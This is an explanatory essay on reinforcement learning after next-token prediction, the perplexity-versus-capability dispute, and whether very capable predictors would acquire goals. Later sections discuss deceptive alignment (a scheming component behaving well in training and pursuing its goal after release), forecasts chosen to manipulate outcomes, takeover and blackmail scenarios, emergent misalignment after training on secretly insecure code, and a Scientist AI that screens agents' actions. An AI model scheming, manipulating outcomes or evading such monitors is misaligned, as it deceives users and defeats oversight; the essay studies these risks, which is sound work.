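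A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> of solving it within *k* attempts. On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves one 10 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent of the time. After training, the model solves the easier problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the harder one. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model scores 45 per cent on average and the base model 5.5 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model scores about 96 per cent and the trained model 50 per cent.

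Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every benchmark they used. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, the share of training problems that a model solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during reinforcement learning, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

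A model can get a numerical answer right by luck if it has enough tries, so the researchers read its working. From a set of school mathematics problems, they picked those that the base model solved in less than 5 per cent of its attempts. It had solved 25 of these at least once, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had correct reasoning. The results were similar in the programming tests, where luck is even less likely because the code has to pass every check.

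Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. For two competition problems, those answers had about the same perplexity as the ones the base model was most likely to write itself. They conclude that the reasoning was already present in the base model and that current reinforcement learning mainly makes it easier to draw out. In contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, performed much better than its base model at every number of attempts.

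This is good evidence that next-token training can teach more reasoning than a single answer shows. But most of the mathematics results use Qwen2.5 models, whose base training included machine-written problems and solutions, so the models may have learned some of their reasoning from that material.

Making existing steps more reliable can also greatly improve a model's success on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it will complete the proof 36 per cent of the time. The trained model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do something that the base model couldn't do in practice. In a test with 256 attempts, the proof would almost certainly appear to be beyond the base model.

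### Longer training and better sampling

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. They also kept the model from settling too early on a narrow range of answers, partly by penalising it for drifting too far from a reference copy and replacing that copy from time to time.

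The trained model solved some of the logic puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the trained model did no better, or did worse, when both had many attempts, as in the earlier study. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. The starting model in *ProRL* was a distilled model, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can exceed the abilities of its starting model, but not that it can exceed those of a pure next-token predictor.

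*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a more recent reply to Yue and colleagues, argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. A curriculum organizes training so that the model can build up to harder tasks. This could work because training on easier problems can make success on harder ones more frequent. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of eight attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing a success, so training on that problem is mostly wasted. If easier problems first raise the success rate to one in ten, more than half the batches will contain a success.

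Other researchers have raised the estimate of what base models can do. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du left the model's weights unchanged and changed only how a program picks its answers. Their method favours whole answers to which the model assigns high probability, whereas lowering the temperature favours probable tokens one at a time.

For example, a model might start its answer with *Suppose* 60 per cent of the time and then continue in one of six equally likely ways, so each of those six answers has a probability of 0.1. The other 40 per cent of the time, it starts with *Let* and always continues in the same way, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. A temperature of 0.25 raises each token's probability to the fourth power before rescaling, so the program picks *Let* only 16 per cent of the time. If the program instead raises the probabilities of the complete answers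 to the fourth power and rescales them, it picks the answer beginning with *Let* 98 per cent of the time.

No program can list every possible answer to a real problem, so Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the versions to which the model assigns a higher probability. On 500 competition mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from about 50 to 75 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. On a programming test, it did slightly better than the reinforcement-trained version. The method uses no answer key, but the model has to generate several times as much text.

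So a large part of what reinforcement learning added to this model was a better way of choosing among answers it could already write. The experiment can't show how much reinforcement learning adds to the largest systems, whose developers use far more of it. Anthropic alone has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the company's training figures.

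### Why practice can succeed where prediction stalls

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues offer a theory of why the combination works. They use the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, which is hard for a network to learn unless the training text shows the intermediate steps. Real text shows such steps only some of the time, so they trained networks on a mixture of examples, few of which included them.

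A network trained to predict such a mixture learns to reproduce it. If 1 per cent of the examples show the working, the network writes out the working 1 per cent of the time and gets those answers right. Otherwise it guesses immediately and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 50.5 per cent, so it looks as though it has learned nothing.

Now suppose a program keeps only the correct attempts and trains the network on them. Every attempt with working is correct, but only half of the guesses are, so the ratio of worked answers to guesses doubles. After ten rounds, the network writes out its working 91 per cent of the time and is about 96 per cent accurate. Its answers also get longer, as real models' answers often do during reinforcement learning, although the program never rewards length.

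Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified model that this recipe learns the task efficiently, provided that the share of worked examples isn't exponentially small in the number of digits. Next-token training alone would need an extreme amount of data or computation. They saw the same effects when they trained Llama models on mixtures of short and long solutions to ordinary mathematics problems.

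In this example, the network learned its method entirely from prediction but became reliable only through practice. One could fairly say that reinforcement learning taught the network nothing new, or that it turned a useless network into a good one. That may be why people can agree on the results of the experiments with larger models and still disagree about how to describe them.

### Reasoning before each word

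Some researchers have applied reinforcement learning to next-word prediction itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Qingxiu Dong and colleagues at Microsoft gave a model with 14 billion weights part of a solution to a competition mathematics problem and had it reason in writing before predicting the next token. They rewarded the model when its prediction matched the real text. This method does not require a collection of problems with known answers, because the next token in any text serves as the answer.

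On the tokens that were hardest to predict, the trained model predicted correctly about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the original model when it predicted immediately. The gain is modest and the method uses a lot of compute, since the model may write hundreds of tokens to predict one. The original model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could work on a model trained only to predict the next word.

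In *RLP* (2025), Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia use a reward that is closer to the log loss:

reward = log *q*(next token | text, thought) − log *q*(next token | text).

The reward is the number of bits that the written thought saves in predicting the text that follows. For example, a thought that works out 37 × 48 can save about 13 bits. Applying the method to a model with 12 billion weights raised its average score on a set of reasoning tests from about 43 to 61 per cent.

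Both methods make up for the reasoning steps that ordinary text leaves out. A model that can write before it predicts could try dividing 8,633 by primes before predicting its factors. These models are still trained to predict the next word of existing text, though they learn from their own attempts. What a predictor can learn therefore depends on both the text and how much thinking its training lets it do before each prediction.

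### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that roughly show how closely prediction loss tracks ability in the largest models. OpenAI's chief scientist began the exchange on 22 November with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. He proposes that companies use perplexity as a common measure of progress and a basis for safety standards.

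A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Perplexity has some advantages as a measure for setting such limits, because it doesn't max out as ordinary tests do and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

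Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its base training. He objects to basing a limit on it, partly because the loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. The table gives some figures from 机器之心's report. The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number.

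| Model | Loss after base training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so only the trends are comparable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on how low loss can go could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more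 capable o3.

The newer Claude models have lower losses and much higher scores, but Anthropic's other training methods were changing at the same time, so we can't tell from this how much of the improvement came from better prediction. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two effects using 19 open-weight reasoning models. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and the perplexity of its base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

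By that estimate, roughly half of recent progress in open models would have happened without better base models. The uncertainty is wide, from 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to the leading companies' models. The release date also stands in for everything that changed over the 18 months, including longer chains of thought and training on stronger models' answers, so the 52 per cent doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

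Loss and capability scores have also improved at different speeds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best capability scores began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining. From early 2026, the loss fell about seven times faster, by Cotra and Denain's (2026) calculation in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, but capability scores did not speed up to match.

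Some of this may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI calculated its losses on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape reflects how the company measured it. Critics also point out that recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that in the open models, perplexities on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together, which makes the choice of text a less likely explanation.

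A model with a high loss can still be capable. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan worries that developers could do something subtler, changing the last stage of base training so that the loss looks worse but the final model is no weaker, and that customers wouldn't mind because they don't pay for a low loss. He also thinks a cap would push companies towards smaller base models with more intense reinforcement learning, which he suspects is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

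Even so, one of OpenAI's findings supports Pachocki's view that better prediction improves more than phrasing. As the loss fell, OpenAI's models could complete more tasks without writing a chain of thought. Kaplan accepts this finding, which is awkward for him because reasoning that a model doesn't write down is harder to monitor. These models had training beyond prediction, so the finding doesn't prove what prediction does alone, but we would expect it if a network that predicts better can also do more of its reasoning before it writes anything.

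## Would a very capable predictor have goals of its own?

When a network does much of its reasoning before it writes anything, people who read its text see less of what it is doing, so it matters more whether something inside the network is pursuing an aim. People often assume that a language model, however capable, would keep the narrow objective of predicting the next word. That can sound reassuring because predicting words seems harmless, or alarming because an agent that cared only about predictable text might want a very dull world.

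### What it would mean to keep a narrow objective

The assumption that the objective stays narrow is true by definition of the training objective, but the network may learn a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the network's output depends only on its own internal workings once training ends. It can therefore keep the goal of predicting well only if training built that goal into it.

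Good predictions don't show that training gave a network goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's "behavioral objective" as, roughly, the goal that a perfect observer would infer from everything the system does. By this definition, even a bottle cap has an objective, which is to keep the bottle closed. Similarly, a network that predicts text extremely well behaves as if it wanted a low loss, whether or not it has that goal.

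A network that wanted a low loss would behave differently from one without that goal only in unfamiliar situations. For example, if a user asked each network to sort a digital library, the first might delete the poems and keep the bus timetables, which are easier to predict, while the second would probably just sort the library.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the mistake is easier to make because "reward" sounds like something an agent would want. If a robot gets a reward for picking up trash, the training program strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise the trash and go towards it. The robot may therefore end up seeking trash rather than reward. Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

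That conclusion is too strong, because the argument shows only that an agent needn't end up wanting reward, and some agents still might. Critics have replied that an agent that plans using a model of the world could work out what produces its reward and aim for that. The equivalent for a next-token predictor would be a network that understood how the training program scored it and chose its outputs to score well. Whether training would produce such a network depends on whether wanting a low loss would ever help a network to get one.

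### Nothing to gain by changing the text

In base training, a goal of changing the world would not help the network predict, because its predictions never affect the text. If the training program instead let the network write the text and scored it on how well it predicted its own words, the best strategy would be to write the same word forever.

janus, who proposed the prediction orthogonality thesis, used this feature of training to argue that a predictor has no direct incentive to control its prompt. A character in a story may want very much to survive, but the model will end the scene and drop the character if that is how such stories usually go. An agent in the traditional sense would try to prevent this.

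In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson apply the same reasoning to an "oracle", an AI that only makes forecasts. Training on historical records could teach an oracle a great deal about the world and how to make its forecasts match what it has learned. This training would not teach it to bring about particular outcomes, because no forecast can change what has already happened.

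This is a good argument about what base training rewards, but it doesn't completely settle what base training produces. A preference that never affected a network's predictions wouldn't raise its loss, so nothing in training would remove it, though there is also no obvious reason why training would create it. The more realistic danger is a habit that helps with prediction in training but has a different effect elsewhere, as with the maze system that learned to go to red things instead of doors. Treutlein and Hudson accept that a model could learn to optimise for something other than accuracy even if training gave it the right incentives.

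### Forecasts that make themselves true

When people act on a model's predictions, the predictions can change the outcome. Researchers call such predictions "performative". Abram Demski explored them in a 2019 story about a start-up with a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic.

The log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance gets the lowest expected loss by saying 70 per cent. But this holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes it doesn't, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

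Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability *p* that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their own money. The actual probability of a bank run is then

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

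The last term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all self-fulfilling. The table compares them with a forecast of 97 per cent, which is not.

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 97% | 94% | 0.36 bits |

An AI that chose its forecast to get a low loss would avoid 60 per cent, even though that forecast is perfectly accurate, because an event with a 60 per cent chance is hard to predict. It would have no preference between forecasting 10 per cent and 90 per cent, since its expected loss is 0.47 bits either way, although the bank would probably survive after the first forecast and fail after the second. Forecasting 97 per cent would give it an even lower loss. That forecast slightly exaggerates the danger, but it frightens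 enough extra customers to make the outcome more predictable.

The exaggeration also occurs in other cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly accurate once its own influence on the outcome is taken into account. In their simulations with a simple form of influence, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For events with two possible outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired, but only by using a rule that rewards accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

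These results are about an AI that considers how its forecast will affect the outcome when it chooses the forecast. Whether training produces such an AI depends on the method. Suppose developers publish the AI's forecast of a bank run, record how often runs follow, and train the AI to match that frequency. If the forecast starts at 50 per cent, runs happen 47.6 per cent of the time, so training lowers it to 47.6 per cent. Fewer customers then panic, runs become rarer still, and the forecast eventually settles at 10 per cent. If it starts at 70 per cent, runs happen 71.8 per cent of the time, and the forecast climbs to 90 per cent. The final forecast is accurate in both cases. Training never compares the outcome with a run to the outcome without one, so the AI doesn't learn to bring about either.

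Now suppose the developers try many forecasts and strengthen the ones that score best. This method does compare the outcomes, and it pushes the AI towards 97 per cent. Treutlein and Hudson list several ways for the incentive to return, including the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use on language models. Another is an automatic search over training settings that keeps those with the lowest total loss. Ordinary base training on existing text has no such incentive, but a company could add one later without intending to.

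Accurate forecasts can also do harm, since a forecast of 90 per cent ruins the bank even if the predictor is honest. Treutlein and Hudson therefore think the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence, which would rule out most advice. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers an adviser that predicts what would happen under each of several decisions. An adviser that aims for accuracy has a reason to steer people towards the decision with the most predictable result, even if a riskier one would be better for them. Hudson shows that this incentive disappears if two or more advisers compete so that one's gain is always another's loss.

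### Choosing what to think about

A predictor might also acquire goals because good prediction needs them. Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind in 2008, which Cohen and Hutter reconstruct in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. In their reconstruction, predicting what a person will do sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and those decisions have to serve the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of all of humanity's resources, so the part of the network that directs its attention would realise this and try to take control of them.

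The early steps of the argument are plausible. To find the factors of 8,633 without writing anything down, a network needs some way of choosing which division to try next, and a good method will favour the divisions most likely to work. One could call this a very small goal, but the step from there to seeking world domination is harder to justify.

Cohen and Hutter point out that taking control of humanity is useful mainly for long-term goals, while a prediction is finished almost at once. Their main reply is that the attention-directing part can't pursue a goal without some model of what its choices do. It could learn a simple model, in which its choices affect only the rest of the calculation, or a more complicated one, in which they also affect the computer, the building and the people outside. Both models fit everything that has happened to it so far, because engineers build computers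 so that the steps of a calculation don't affect the outside world. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect it to learn the simple model, in which taking over the world isn't an available choice.

They also consider the objection that the network might acquire the complicated model as a by-product of learning to predict people, since that requires understanding the Earth, which includes the computer running the network. They answer that a description of the Earth includes only what the computer actually did. To weigh its options, the network would also need to know how the Earth would have been different if it had chosen otherwise. That takes extra machinery, which nothing in training requires.

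I don't think this argument is a guarantee, and Cohen and Hutter put "probably" in their title. It assumes that training favors simple models, and it applies only while the network's choices have no visible effects outside the calculation. When a network sends emails and reads the replies, those effects become visible, so the simple model no longer fits if developers train the network on these exchanges.

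Cohen and Hutter also respond to a more worrying possibility, which they trace to Hubinger and colleagues. A network might contain a part that has a long-term goal and understands that it is in training. This part would produce good predictions so that training would not change it, then pursue its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter object that the network would also need a part that does the actual predicting. During training, the scheming part's only useful job would be to approve the predictor's work, which they say takes no intelligence. They expect training to gradually remove the scheming part or put its weights to better use.

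This argument is persuasive if the network's machinery for scheming is separate from its machinery for prediction. If the network used the same machinery to scheme and to predict what human planners would do, removing it would make the predictions worse, so training would tend to keep it. Cohen and Hutter are right, though, that people had argued only that this kind of deception could happen, and that their main examples came from reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

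### Preparing for later words

Base training can reward a network for computing things that help it predict later words, though not for changing the text. A transformer stores the results of its calculations at each token and can use them at later tokens. When training adjusts the weights to improve the prediction of the fiftieth word, it also adjusts the calculations at the first forty-nine. A network could therefore learn to predict the current word slightly worse if that improves its predictions of later ones.

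Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether networks calculate things that are useless for the current token but help with later ones, which they call pre-caching. The alternative, which they call leaving breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the current token happens to help with later ones too. To tell the two apart, they trained some networks "myopically", so that the loss at each token could not adjust the calculations at earlier tokens. Any information such a network leaves that helps with later tokens must be breadcrumbs.

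The researchers began with an artificial task in which some answers required adding up the sines of ten earlier numbers. Computing each sine as its number arrived made the sum easy, but didn't help with the answer at that moment. Networks with ordinary training learned to do this, even when only one answer in a hundred needed the sum. Their loss was below 0.1, while the myopic networks' loss was around 1, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. So transformers can learn to compute in advance what they will need later when a task demands it.

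Ordinary language required much less preparation for later words. A small GPT-2 network with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 in natural-logarithm units with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later words worsened the ordinary network's prediction at each token. They trained another network that could read the ordinary network's stored calculations but had to predict only the next word. Its loss was 3.26, so the preparation raised the ordinary network's loss by about 0.02, or 0.03 bits.

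When they repeated the comparison on models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, preparation mattered more in the larger ones. The passages were only 64 tokens long, and today's leading models are far larger than any they tested, so the small figure for GPT-2 is weak evidence about them.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that how much a model looks ahead depends on the task. The information a network held about future tokens faded steadily with distance on text generated from a formal grammar, but on a path-finding task it held a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead. This fits the finding that models often select a rhyming word before they write the line.

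This preparation gives the network no incentive to interfere with anything. A network that computes a sine early is preparing for a later prediction that it will have to make regardless, much as someone who packs an umbrella because of the forecast isn't trying to change the weather. The results do count against the claim that a next-token predictor prepares only for the next token. Developers who wanted such a predictor would have to train it specifically for that, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this myopic training might make models easier to understand and safer.

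### Goals that come with the characters

A predictor with no goals can still write the words of characters who have them, which is a central point of the simulator account. This is harmless in a story, but developers now connect models to email accounts, web browsers and company databases, and a program that carries out whatever the text says will also carry out a character's plans. A threatening email does the same harm to its recipient whether the network wanted to send it or was only predicting what a ruthless character would write.

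Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen in which a model comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, then continues the story in the expected way by taking over the world. They reply that a person who writes such a story doesn't know how to take over the world, so a good imitation of that person would contain only a vague plan that wouldn't work. This argument is reassuring about takeover by a pure imitator, but less so about smaller crimes, because novelists do know how to write a blackmail letter. It also wouldn't apply to a model that could plan better than the people it learned from.

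How hard do these characters try? Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured whether models use their full abilities to pursue a goal that a user gives them. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model is capable of − random result).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. The model builds a tower of 17 centimetres but could have reached 18 if it had used its abilities fully. Its score is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 centimetres possible above the random average. The score measures how fully a model uses its abilities, so a model with poor abilities can still score 1.

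To find out what a model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately. In one part, the model had to estimate the height of a block from unreliable measurements, which it could repeat any number of times. The models did this reasonably well when they had nothing else to do. When it was the first step in building a tower, every model took fewer measurements, and most built worse towers as a result. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

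Of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. All eight models are now old, and developers have since worked hard on making models finish long tasks, so the scores probably don't describe current models. The experiment still shows that a trained model can have the skill to do a task but not persist at it.

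The study by Everitt and colleagues doesn't show whether the models had goals of their own. They measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt, and they mention that companies also train models to be helpful and keep answers short. A model that stops measuring early might be lazy, or it might be following a learned preference for brevity. All the models had further training after the base stage, so the study didn't test pure predictors.

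Further training can change a character in ways its developers did not choose. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

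This is hard to explain if training only teaches a model to write bad code. It makes more sense if the model in effect infers what sort of character would write such code. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users is probably malicious in other ways, while one that helps a teacher probably isn't. This fits the proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that the assistant is a character refined by later training. On this view, a model's goals, if we want to call them that, come largely from human writing about people and machines, and a small amount of training can bring out different ones.

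### A scientist without goals

Some researchers hope to make use of the fact that a system can predict without wanting anything. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but not act in it. One part would propose theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so the system would not rely on a single theory when several fit the evidence. That June, Bengio announced LawZero, a non-profit to develop the idea.

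A Scientist AI differs from a language model in what it predicts. A base model asked about a disputed medical treatment estimates what people would write about it, including people who are mistaken or lying. A Scientist AI is supposed to treat their statements as evidence and estimate whether the treatment works. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it to screen the actions of other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate program would block the action if that probability was too high.

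The bank run is a problem for this design too, because people would act on a Scientist AI's answers. A system trained only to match existing evidence would have no reason to push events in one direction, but its honest answer could still cause a panic. Using it as a guard avoids some of this, because it is then asked whether a particular action would do harm if someone took it. The larger uncertainty is whether a system without goals can be as useful as one with them. Choosing a good experiment takes planning. A Scientist AI could rank experiments by how much it expected to learn from each and leave people to pick one, but a company whose agent ran its own experiments might make faster progress.

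### When ability stops coming from imitation

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), is much more pessimistic about the long run. It starts from the observation that an AI could never found successful companies or invent new sciences by chance, so there must be some explanation of how it finds the right actions. According to the essay, only two explanations are workable in practice.

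One explanation is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. The essay argues that today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't. The other explanation is consequentialism, in which the AI has certain outcomes as goals and searches for actions that will bring them about. This kind of search uses any method that works unless something rules it out. For example, an AI told to make someone happy may drug them, and an AI told not to lie may learn only to avoid getting caught.

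On this account, a model that relies on imitation will never get far beyond what people have written. An AI that does, whether a modified language model or something entirely new, will have to rely on consequentialism. A superintelligent AI would therefore lack the safety that comes from imitating people.

To support this, the essay's author asks readers to imagine sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without anyone giving them training data. The author thinks that current language models could not do the same. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would accumulate. Only testing whether ideas work in practice would prevent this. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text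 would be "diluted away".

The claim that language models can't go far beyond human writing looks weaker now that OpenAI's models have proved new mathematics. The author could reply that those models had also been trained on their own attempts, so they weren't relying only on imitation. If so, the important question is whether this training makes a model ruthless in general or only very determined to find proofs.

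One reader questioned the choice between imitation and ruthlessness. Humans are consequentialists too, in that they plan, test their ideas and keep what works, and they invented everything in the author's example without all being sociopaths. An AI that imitated people well enough might also imitate how they learn and invent, along with the social instincts that restrain them. The author accepts that evolution gave people these instincts, but doubts that a language model can acquire the human learning process by training on text. The author thinks a model that had read the diaries of a thousand people who spent a month studying a branch of mathematics would know the subject and the mistakes beginners make, but still wouldn't know how to learn a subject that nobody had written about.

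The same reader thought that a language model with reinforcement learning and a better memory could probably make progress in the sealed world, but that its developers would be likely to make it ruthless by accident. This worry is narrower than the essay's, and researchers can investigate it now. They can train a base model for longer and longer on tasks that reward only results, and check at each stage whether it still rejects effective but cruel plans that most people would reject.
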